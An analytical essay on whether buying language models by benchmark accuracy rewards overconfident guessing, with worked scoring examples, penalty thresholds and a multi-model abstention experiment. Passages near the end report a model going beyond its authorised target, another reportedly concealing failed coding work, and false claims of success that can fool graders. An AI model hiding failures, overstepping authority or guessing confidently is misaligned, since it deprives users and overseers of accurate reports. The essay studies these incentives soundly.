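# Does buying AI models by their accuracy scores favour overconfident models?

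## Accuracy, overconfidence and the idea of buyers as a selection process

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to language models, programs that write text in reply to questions or instructions, and buyers have dozens to choose from. Developers and independent testers run these models on fixed sets of questions (benchmarks) and publish the scores. The headline score, which vendors and public rankings put first, is usually accuracy, the share of all test questions that the model answered correctly. Wrong answers and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing never lowers a model's accuracy. Buyers who go by accuracy may therefore be favouring models that guess, and if vendors build more of what sells, guessing could become more common.

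Suppose a buyer is choosing between two OpenAI models from 2025 using only their accuracy on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The buyer would pick o4-mini, which scored 24%, over gpt-5-thinking-mini, which scored 22%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the source of these scores, also reports that o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and declined 52%. The buyer would therefore have chosen a model that gives two more right answers per hundred questions and 49 more wrong ones.

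### Ten questions

For example, two models with the same knowledge take a ten-question test. Both get the same five questions right and make the same mistake on a sixth. Both have little knowledge relevant to the other four. The careful model abstains on all four, meaning it answers "I don't know". The guessing model attempts all four and gets one right by luck.

| | Careful model | Guessing model |
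|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 6 |
| Wrong | 1 | 4 |
| "I don't know" | 4 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 60% |
| Error rate | 10% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 20% | 100% |
| Net score | 40 | 20 |

The error rate is the share of all ten questions that the model answered wrongly. The hallucination rate has a different denominator, which causes confusion. In ordinary use, a "hallucination" is a confident, plausible falsehood, and OpenAI's article uses "rate of hallucination" to mean the error rate. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the testing company Artificial Analysis instead divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. That formula would give the two OpenAI models rates of about 99% and 33%. The figure describes how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, but it is nearly useless on its own, because a model with nine right answers and one wrong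 one has a hallucination rate of 100%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the benchmark, keeps accuracy and hallucination rate as separate measures and recommends the benchmark to people choosing a model for a particular field.

Net score is the share right minus the share wrong, on a scale from −100 to 100. It reverses the ranking in the example.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. If the guessing model gives 90% confidence for each of its ten answers and gets six right, its stated confidence is 30 percentage points too high. In practice, ten questions are too few to judge calibration.

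### Answering too often and claiming too much

A model is overconfident if it answers when it would do better to abstain, or if it states more confidence than its record supports.

Whether an answer is worth giving depends on the error penalty, L, which is the number of points a wrong answer loses. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − L(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 1, the penalty built into net score, the break-even point is 50%. With L = 3 it is 75%, and with L = 9 it is 90%. The guessing model's four long shots, each with perhaps a 25% chance of being right, fall below all three of these thresholds. Accuracy sets L = 0, so a guess never scores worse than an abstention.

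Guessing isn't a fault in itself. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast an invented expansion of an acronym with an invented capacity limit for a lift. Artificial Analysis (2025) similarly allows for guessing in programming, where an attempt that may not work can still be useful. To make clear how much a wrong guess matters, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, a format they call an open rubric. A model that is told a wrong answer loses three points, and still answers with a 40% chance of being right, is overconfident by the standard it was given.

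Models with similar accuracy scores can differ in how well they judge their own chances of success, and the scores don't show this difference. In *MarketBench* (2026), a study of whether AI agents could bid for work, six models estimated their chances on 93 software-repair tasks before attempting them. The models succeeded on 75% to 81% of the tasks, but their average estimates ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview greatly overestimated its chances, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini underestimated theirs.

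Conversely, a model can abstain sensibly without stating its confidence as a percentage. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call this behavioural calibration in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A tester can check it by comparing how many answers the model gets right and wrong under several stated penalties for errors.

The distinction matters for purchasing because only needless answering can raise accuracy. If a vendor retrained a model to say "certainly" instead of "probably" and changed nothing else, its accuracy score would stay the same, so buyers comparing scores could not select for the change directly. The change would have to spread through people's reactions to the answers themselves. Axios, in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), observes that ordinary chatbot use encourages people to assume that polished answers are correct.

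### How purchases could shape a product nobody asked for

Biologists have a theory of how repeated sorting changes a population without anyone intending the result. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces natural selection to three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Lewontin adds that inheritance may be cultural and that competition for something scarce is not essential, since two strains of bacteria with unlimited food will still change in proportion if one divides faster. Similarly, the mix of models in a growing AI market could change without any vendor going out of business.

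For overconfidence and buyers, the principles become three conditions:

- **Variation:** the models on offer differ in overconfidence.
- **Choice:** buyers' decisions track that difference, whether or not they notice it.
- **Inheritance:** vendors carry the winning trait into their next models, or rivals copy it.

Selection pressure is the tendency of repeated choices like these to make a trait more common, whether or not the trait is wanted. In an invented example, half the models on sale are guessers, each guesser sells three copies for every two sold by a careful model, and the mix of models in each new generation matches the previous generation's sales. Guessers then make up 60% of the first new generation, 69% of the second and 84% of the fourth. The result depends heavily on how closely new models follow past sales. If only half of them do and the rest are split evenly between guessing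 and careful designs, the guessers' share levels off at about 59%. If buyers have no preference, it stays at 50%.

The nearest precedent is *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016), which examines why weak research methods survive decades of criticism. Its main example is statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. Across 44 reviews of published research in the social and behavioural sciences, average power to detect small effects was 0.24, with no sign of improvement over six decades. Smaldino and McElreath argue that laboratories running low-effort, weak studies publish more, win more posts and train more students, who adopt the same habits. In their simulation, selection for high output leads to poorer methods even though every scientist is honest. According to a follow-up, *Open science and modified funding lotteries*,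 this process requires only a bottleneck in hiring or promotion and a numerical measure that people can exploit to get through it.

This is good evidence that the argument is coherent. It's weaker evidence that the process happened, because statistical power would also stay flat if large studies cost too much, and Smaldino and McElreath themselves call their empirical case persuasive but not conclusive. Anyone applying the idea to AI would likewise need evidence that the mechanism operates, beyond showing that it could.

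*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the idea of natural selection to AI, but with a much larger concern: future AI agents that deceive people and seek power. Its account of how traits pass between products is relevant here. Suppliers keep improving what sells, and competitors imitate it. Even developers who train a new model from scratch reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Hendrycks adds that merely appearing useful can also get a product adopted. The paper treats the three conditions for natural selection as easily met for AI agents in general, but that doesn't establish that they hold for overconfidence in models sold to one group of customers.

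Buying also shapes models much less directly and precisely than training does. During training, an algorithm repeatedly scores the model's outputs and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A purchase comes after the model is finished, and affects which models stay on sale, which methods get the next budget and which designs rivals copy. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) separates the training signal from the ranking of released models, and both from the decision to deploy a product, where wrong medical or legal answers do harm. A buyer who relies on accuracy uses a ranking score to make a deployment decision, although the score doesn't account for the harm errors cause. Buyers could then affect later models only through the vendor. Kalai and colleagues describe a possible route, in which developers in effect optimise scores throughout development,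 including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Accuracy scores may track a model's knowledge quite well until sales depend on them, and less well after that.

### Other explanations for the same market

If the best-selling models turn out to be overconfident, buyers may still have picked them for their knowledge. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober distinguishes traits that evolve because there is selection for them from traits that are merely correlated with the selected ones. *From Toys to Games* describes his example of a toy in which balls of various sizes and colours fall through a stack of platforms whose holes get narrower towards the bottom. If all the smallest balls happen to be green, only green balls reach the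 base, even though the toy sorts them by size.

Unlike colour, guessing adds something to accuracy. A model's score is the share of questions it knew plus the share it guessed correctly, and either part could account for the gap between winning and losing models. In the ten-question example, the whole gap is luck by design. If a new model knows 20 points more than its rival and gains another two by guessing, buyers are choosing knowledge and the guessing hardly matters. A tester can estimate the split by telling both models that wrong answers carry no penalty, so that both make their best guess every time. The remaining gap is roughly the difference in knowledge. When guessing is incidental, it can still spread, just as the green balls all end up at the bottom, but a buyer could ask for a model with the same knowledge and fewer guesses and give up little accuracy.

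Scores may also matter much less than the hypothesis assumes. A hospital that already stores its records with one cloud provider may take whatever model that provider offers, and a bank may rule out every vendor that fails its security review. If price, security and existing contracts settle most purchases, accuracy scores have little effect on which models are bought. Tender documents that publish the weight given to each criterion would help test this, as would sales figures from periods when the rankings changed and prices didn't. Scores may also determine the shortlist while price determines the winner. A few lucky guesses could then affect whether a model near the cut-off is shortlisted, but would make little difference for other models.

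Probably the most serious rival explanation is that the pressure comes from researchers' leaderboards and would exist without any buyers. OpenAI argues, without reference to customers, that scoreboards that count only accuracy motivate developers to build models that guess. Artificial Analysis likewise places the incentive on the models and "the labs training them". A laboratory may want a high rank for its reputation, or simply use the score to measure its own progress. If leaderboards are the only source of the pressure, new purchasing rules would change little while the leaderboards stayed the same. The two explanations are hard to separate, since buyers read leaderboards too and a laboratory may want the top place to attract them. Cases where the two incentives differ would be informative. For instance, if large customers insisted on low error rates while public rankings still rewarded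 accuracy, the next model's behaviour would show which had more influence.

### What would count as evidence

Buyers can select for guessing only if the models on their shortlist differ in how often they guess. Evidence of this variation would be a set of models with similar accuracy and clearly different error rates, available to the same buyers at comparable prices. The differences should persist when the test is repeated and when the questions are reworded. Past selection could itself have removed such differences, so finding that all models guess equally often today would not rule it out.

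The choice condition is harder to establish. A correlation between overconfidence and market share isn't enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out that different rates of success leave open whether the trait or chance caused the success, and large vendors sell a lot for many reasons. An experiment would be more convincing. Purchasing staff would compare product sheets for two models that differ only in how they handle uncertainty, with one group seeing only accuracy and another also seeing error rates. If only the first group prefers the model that guesses, the missing error rates explain that preference. If both groups prefer it, buyers may want a model that always answers. Evidence that buyers routinely run their own trials and reject models for wrong answers would count against the condition.

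Evidence of inheritance would include successors that keep a best-selling model's guessing habits and rivals that adopt them. The best evidence would be records that connect a training decision to sales won or lost. Unlike animals evolving by natural selection, vendors can see which traits are being selected and train against them. OpenAI's published rules for its models already rank admitting uncertainty above giving confident information that may be wrong, but a stated intention is weak evidence either way. If a best-selling model guessed often and its successor had a lower hallucination rate, that would be much stronger evidence against inheritance. A lower error rate would be a worse test, because errors should fall anyway as models learn more.

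## How accuracy scoring ranks guessing above admitting uncertainty

Accuracy scores can pass a preference for guessing on to buyers only if the scoring itself rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove that it does whenever a right answer earns one point and everything else, including "I don't know", earns nothing. The proof takes four steps:

1. An abstention scores 0, whatever the right answer turns out to be.
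2. An answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so its average score is simply its chance of being right.
3. The list of possible answers is finite and at least one of them is right. Their chances therefore add up to at least 1, and they can't all be zero.
4. Some answer therefore has a chance above zero, and giving it scores more on average than abstaining.

OpenAI gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. If it guesses a date, it has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over a thousand such questions, a model that always guesses will on average get about 3 right and 997 wrong, and it will still rank higher on accuracy than a model that says "I don't know" every time.

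The proof holds whatever the model believes. It also covers models that search the web, as OpenAI noted in its 2025 preprint, because a search sometimes fails to settle the question and the model must still choose between guessing and saying "I don't know". The proof applies only to questions with a right answer other than "I don't know". Many questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, have no such answer, such as who planted a bomb when the text mentions only two people fleeing the scene. For those questions, the answer key counts "I don't know" as correct.

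How many points a guess earns depends on the test format. Ravikumar notes that a blind guess beats abstaining on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, while on open-answer tests such as GSM8K, a set of maths problems, the model needs at least some information to go on. A hundred blind guesses earn 25 points on average when each question has four options, and about a quarter of a point when the questions ask for birthdays. However, multiple-choice exams often have no "I don't know" option, so most models probably answer everything, leaving little difference in guessing for buyers to select on. Open-answer tests give fewer points per guess but leave models more room to differ in how often they guess.

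### The break-even point

A penalty of L points for each wrong answer changes when guessing is worthwhile. An answer with a chance *p* of being right then scores *p* − L(1 − *p*) on average. This is above zero, the score for not answering, when *p* > L(1 − *p*). Adding L*p* to both sides gives *p*(1 + L) > L, and dividing by 1 + L gives the break-even rule stated earlier, to answer only if *p* > L/(1 + L).

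| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Average score of a 25% guess | Average score of a 60% guess | Average score of a 95% answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.25 | +0.60 | +0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.50 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.00 | −0.60 | +0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.50 | −3.00 | +0.50 |

L is also the number of right answers it takes to make up for one wrong one, and a buyer will probably find it easiest to choose L on that basis. If one wrong answer about a drug dose does as much harm as nine right ones do good, L is 9.

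Examiners have long used such penalties on people. OpenAI lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the American AMC mathematics competitions and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE as tests that penalise or once penalised wrong answers, or that give equivalent credit for a blank. On a four-option question, a penalty of a third of a point makes a blind guess worth nothing on average.

The same incentive can take the form of a reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* turns this scheme into the first one, with L = *t*/(1 − *t*), so the two always rank models identically. Credit of 0.75 for abstaining matches a penalty of 3. (The preprint prints 2 here, which would put the threshold at 67%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold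 Compliance* (2026), a follow-up study of open language models, corrects it.)

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third version, in which a right answer earns 1 − τ and a wrong one loses τ. At τ = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The break-even chance of being right is again τ. The paper warns that the rule gives the model a reason to abstain but doesn't ensure that the model knows how likely it is to be right. This limitation applies to all three versions.

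### How small a penalty reverses the choice

The two OpenAI models from the previous section show that even a small penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking by accuracy. If a model's score on SimpleQA is the percentage it gets right minus L times the percentage it gets wrong, gpt-5-thinking-mini, the small version of GPT-5's reasoning model, scores 22 − 26L, and o4-mini scores 24 − 75L. With no penalty, o4-mini ranks higher. The scores are equal when 49L = 2, or L ≈ 0.04, and gpt-5-thinking-mini ranks higher at any larger penalty.

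At any higher penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher. OpenAI rounded its figures to whole percentages, so the exact crossover could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.06. Even so, a buyer who thinks a wrong answer does at least a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good should choose the model with the lower accuracy. With L = 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and the other model scores −51, both below the 0 that a program would score by answering "I don't know" to every question.

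Kalai and colleagues later reran both models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They gave the models the questions once on their own and once with an added instruction never to abstain.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
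| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With the plain questions, o4-mini scores 4.6 points higher on accuracy than the smaller GPT-5 model and gives 56 more wrong answers per hundred questions. The two models therefore tie at L ≈ 0.08, which is about twice the first estimate but still tiny. The smaller GPT-5 model scored six points lower here than in OpenAI's own figures, possibly because of different settings. That difference is larger than the gap between the two models in either run. When buyers rank models on a gap of two or three points, the ranking may therefore reflect differences in test conditions.

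Telling the models to guess reverses their order. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rises to 21.8%, while o4-mini's barely changes because it was already guessing. So o4-mini's whole lead came from answering more often, and GPT-5-mini was slightly more knowledgeable. Both differences in accuracy are statistically significant (P < 0.01).

The same figures suggest that most of the guesses GPT-5-mini withheld would have been wrong. When instructed to answer, it answered a further 61.7% of the questions, and its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed about the same, roughly one in eleven of the extra guesses was right. If a right answer earns one point, abstaining on these questions was better for anyone who would deduct more than about a tenth of a point for a wrong answer, but accuracy scoring counted abstaining as a failure.

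This is one pair of models from one company, chosen because it illustrates the point well. It shows that accuracy scores can rank a less knowledgeable model first, but not how often that happens.

### Telling the model how wrong answers count

The instruction to guess is an example of an open rubric, which states the scoring rule in the question. Ordinary benchmark questions use a closed rubric, where the tester knows the rule but the question doesn't mention it. In their open rubric for plain accuracy, Kalai and colleagues instruct the model, "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure", and add that an abstention counts as incorrect. For a 75% threshold, the model should abstain if its chance of being right is below 75%, and abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer.

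Penalties for errors are an old idea, but testers have usually applied them after the model has answered. OpenAI argues for stating them in the question. The right penalty depends on the use, so developers are unlikely to agree on one, and a model tuned for mild penalties will do badly under severe ones. If the penalty is unstated, no model can be best in general unless it is always right. Once the question states the penalty, the best policy at every level is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. Grading would still be objective even if the thresholds were random.

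In a test of this behavioural calibration, more abstention at higher penalties is a good sign but not enough. If a model answers only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, more than 75% of its answers should be right, and a lower figure means it is answering too often. A model that is really applying the threshold should also abstain on much the same questions however the instructions are worded. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* includes three versions that imply the same threshold. One takes off 3 points for a mistake, another gives 0.75 points for "I don't know" and a third states only the 75% threshold.

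### An experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues used open rubrics to test whether a developer who goes by the score would want to adopt a remedy for hallucination. In February 2026 they put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to each of four leading models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and the experiment cost $2,778.56.

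The remedy was a consistency check. The model answers the question twice, independently, then reads both answers and judges whether they agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and if they don't, it replies "I don't know". The idea is that a model will tend to repeat a date it has learned, but will often give a different date the second time if it is inventing one. The check can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently.

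The table shows each result without the check and then with it, in points out of 100. Each error rate is the accuracy minus the published net score, so rounding may put it off by a point.

| Model | Accuracy, plain question | Error rate, plain question | Net score, plain question | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, told L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
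| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

On the plain questions, the check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer targeting accuracy would reject it.

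Some of that lost accuracy is a real loss. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check withheld about 29 answers per hundred questions, and 10 of them were right. Withholding them is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point. For GPT-5 the figure is nearer a quarter. Both thresholds are much higher than the 0.04 and 0.08 in the comparison between the two small models, so a buyer who wants answers and can easily verify them might reasonably prefer Gemini without the check. The objection to accuracy scoring is that it sets the penalty at zero for every buyer.

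When the question stated the scoring rule, the remedy raised every score in the experiment, including accuracy and the scores at penalties of 3 and 9, which the table omits. The accuracy gain of one or two points came from a different procedure, however. A check that abstains is useless when the rule forbids abstaining, so Kalai and colleagues replaced it with a prompt that asks the model to pick the better of its two answers. This is arguably fair, since a system given the rule can choose a procedure to suit it, but the gain isn't evidence that a model can abstain without losing accuracy.

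Stating the rule raised net scores even without the remedy. When the question mentioned a penalty of 1, Grok 4's net score rose from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. These models could hold back more often than they did by default, so some of their guessing is default behaviour that a vendor could presumably change without making the model more knowledgeable.

They still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model gave were right. Each question included an instruction to answer only when more than 75% confident, so by that standard all four models were overconfident.

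The row for Claude Opus 4.5 may be the most useful to buyers. It trails GPT-5 by 12 points on ordinary accuracy but by 4 when both are told to guess, so about two-thirds of the gap reflects how often each model answers. On net score with the plain questions, it moves from last place to second. But Gemini 3 Pro comes first in every column by a wide margin, so a buyer using any of these scores would have chosen it. Kalai and colleagues caution that they didn't design the experiment to compare models, since they used default settings and didn't adjust for cost.

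### Ten popular benchmarks

SimpleQA's scoring would matter less if the other tests that developers care about penalised errors. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on a single test of their own.

| Benchmark | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
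|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Choosing the right option | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Choosing the right option or matching the answer exactly | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | An answer equivalent to the correct one | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The right option or an equivalent answer | None |
| IFEval | Following the instructions given | None |
| SWE-bench | A software fix that passes the tests | None |
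| WildBench | A grade from 1 to 10 by another language model | Some |

Even WildBench, the one exception, may favour guessing. Its marking guide gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, which reasonably describes "I don't know". It gives 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Several of the other tests also use language models as markers, and these sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which slightly rewards bluffing too.

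The leaderboards date from June 2025, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating that year. Ten benchmarks are also a small selection, since the HELM project alone has hundreds of tests, and some, including BBQ, accept "I don't know". But the review looked at the tests on the front page, which developers have most reason to care about. Ravikumar also found no reward for abstaining in four older leaderboard tests (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K).

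The count of nine out of ten is sound evidence of the incentive's direction but little evidence of its strength, which depends on how often guesses succeed. A guess on a four-option science question will be right a quarter of the time, while a guessed fix to a large program will almost never pass its tests.

Kalai and colleagues conclude from this review that publishing more tests for hallucination won't be enough. A model that does very well on one of these tests because it abstains sensibly still loses points on the existing benchmarks. They want those benchmarks to adopt open rubrics instead. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which OpenAI quotes, gives some support to their first point, describing hallucination benchmarks as having "struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

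### Why calibration error doesn't fill the gap

Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, and in mid-2025 it was above 70% for most models. A buyer can't use it to measure hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues show with two extreme cases. A model that gets every question wrong, and states 0% confidence each time, has a calibration error of zero. If a model states 0% confidence but gets every question right, it never hallucinates, yet its calibration error is the worst possible.

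A less extreme case has the same problem. A model that answers every question with 20% confidence and gets 20% right is perfectly calibrated, even though most of its answers are wrong. Calibration error measures whether the model overstates its confidence, but not whether it should have answered at all, because the model states its confidence only after producing an answer. This hardly matters for users who heed a warning of 20% confidence, but others will copy the answer and ignore the number, and they would often be better off if the model had withheld the answer.

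### Where the argument stops

Accuracy scoring explains why guessing survives, but Kalai and colleagues trace the wrong answers themselves to pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They prove that a model's rate of false statements after this stage is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. The model can learn to judge spelling because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

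Later training is supposed to correct this, and it can. OpenAI describes a system that would never hallucinate because it would answer only from a fixed list of questions and answers or with a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Better scoring would remove one reason not to build more cautious models, but developers would still have to build them.

Models also gain less from guessing as they improve. A model that knows 95% of the answers can gain at most five percentage points by guessing, and OpenAI reports that some models already come close to 100% on SimpleQA. But OpenAI expects that some questions in harder tests and real use will remain unanswerable, because the information isn't available or the question is ambiguous.

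Three of the four people who wrote the *Nature* article work or used to work at OpenAI, and its leading example favours a newer OpenAI model over an older one. This doesn't affect the proof, which anyone can check in a few minutes. It matters more for the choice of examples and for the claim that scoring is a main cause of the problem, since that claim moves some of the responsibility from the companies that train the models to the people who write the tests. The experimental code is public, and the results of the four-model experiment don't favour OpenAI, whose GPT-5 had one of the two highest error rates. The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy would count against a remedy, but not that any developer has rejected one for that reason.

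Short factual questions with one correct answer are the easiest to score. A biography can contain thirty true statements and two false ones, and scoring it as right or wrong loses most of what a reader would want to know. A model can also signal doubt without abstaining, by saying "I would guess", leaving out an uncertain detail or asking what the user meant. A score that sorts responses only into correct, incorrect and abstained has no category for these, although they may often be the most useful.

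People rarely tell a chatbot how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics, which leave the penalty for errors unstated, have the advantage of being closer to ordinary use. A model could follow every stated penalty and still misjudge the stakes when a nurse asks about a dose without mentioning one. Testing for this would require closed-rubric questions with penalties that match the harm in each case, and someone would have to set those penalties.

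## What vendors publish, and why the winning score overstates the model

Error rates and abstention rates can affect a purchase only if buyers see them. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that developers now show what their models can do mostly in press releases and company blog posts, rather than in peer-reviewed papers. They recorded every benchmark highlighted in the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

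Developers highlighted at least one benchmark in 112 of the 139 releases that Baack and colleagues analysed, and 231 different benchmarks in total. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's releases, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Buyers therefore have few tests on which they can compare many models. The most popular benchmark, the 2025 edition of the American school mathematics competition AIME, appeared in 46.8% of the 139 releases, and the fifteenth most popular in only 16%.

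Of the three most popular benchmarks, only GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, gives a blind guess much chance of being right. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and LiveCodeBench requires working programs. Kalai and colleagues' review of ten benchmarks included six of the fifteen most popular, in the same or a closely related version, and none of those six gives any credit for "I don't know".

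Baack and colleagues sorted the 231 benchmarks into 22 categories according to what their creators say they measure. None is for calibration or abstention. The closest is factuality, which covers knowledge of simple, verifiable facts and the ability to avoid hallucinations. Their breakdown by year of publication implies that this category contains 11 benchmarks, just under 5% of the total. SimpleQA is the only factuality benchmark in the top fifteen, at number eight.

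These counts don't show how many announcements gave an error rate, because Baack and colleagues merged different measures from the same benchmark into one entry. An announcement that gave only SimpleQA accuracy looks the same as one that also gave the share of wrong answers. Calibration results could be hidden in the same way, since Humanity's Last Exam produces both an accuracy score and a calibration error. The accompanying dataset, *benchmarking cultures 25*, lists some tests for false statements, such as FActScore, which splits a long text into separate claims and checks each one. But it includes a benchmark only if its name and score appeared in a main table or figure, so a statement in the text that a model hallucinates less wouldn't count.

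The study also leaves out model cards and system cards, the longer technical documents that many developers publish alongside a model. It therefore covers only what developers advertise, not everything they disclose. Baack and colleagues found that none of the highlighted benchmarks dealt with bias, potential harms or safety, and note that developers usually reserve those subjects for model cards.

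Outsiders could fill the gap by running the missing tests, but they seldom test the same model on the same benchmark as the developer. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

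### Launch pages in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its flagship model of September 2026, opens by reporting that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Guessing can add almost nothing to scores this high. A buyer also learns little from them about what the model does when it doesn't know the answer, because that hardly ever happened on these tests.

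The page then reports a test of behaviour on difficult or impossible tasks. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI put this result about restraint near the top of the page, which counts against the idea that vendors advertise only capability. However, a model that stays within its authority can still give wrong answers with great confidence.

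Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promoted the next versions with "better results on demanding tasks" at lower cost. Its section headings cover professional documents, computer use, coding style and cybersecurity, then "Safety and alignment", then prices. None mentions errors or hallucinations. OpenAI's separate *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception".

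Early reports suggest that this placement matters. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) relays a report by The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra concealed failed coding work twice as often in OpenAI's internal testing. Owen adds that the headline doesn't say what OpenAI compared it with, and a second-hand figure with no baseline is weak evidence. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (极客公园, 2026), from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, contrasts the model's official scores with developers' complaints that it was unstable and hallucinated more. These were first impressions from within about a day of the launch. The model had placed second on Artificial Analysis's general index with 62 points, behind Claude Fable 5.2 with 65.

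Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the first-place model, has a table of 14 benchmarks covering coding, business tasks, science, cybersecurity, protein design, robotics and office work. None of them measures hallucination, calibration or abstention. The table includes the model's 74.2% score on Humanity's Last Exam but not its calibration error. The page also says the model "keeps itself honest on long runs" by flagging results that don't reproduce, but gives no figure for this. It refers readers to the system card for safety results.

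The table includes some results that are unfavourable to Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats it by 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. On AA-Briefcase, which tests office work, Fable 5.2 beats Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when scored against a marking guide, but loses by 1785 to 1800 on an Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons. The vendor could have published only the marking-guide scores. According to a footnote, each laboratory's score on one of the cybersecurity tests comes from a different set of tasks, so the figures in that row aren't comparable.

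Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) similarly introduces an earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, with its scores on coding and agentic benchmarks, including 76.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Most of these headline scores measure finished work, such as a repaired program or a completed form, where the nearest equivalent to "I don't know" is reporting that the task failed. A pass rate gives zero for both an honest report of failure and a false claim of success, although the false claim is much worse for the buyer because the mistake may go unnoticed until the software is in use. A false claim raises the pass rate only if it sometimes fools the marker, so the incentive to make one is weaker than the incentive to guess at factual questions.

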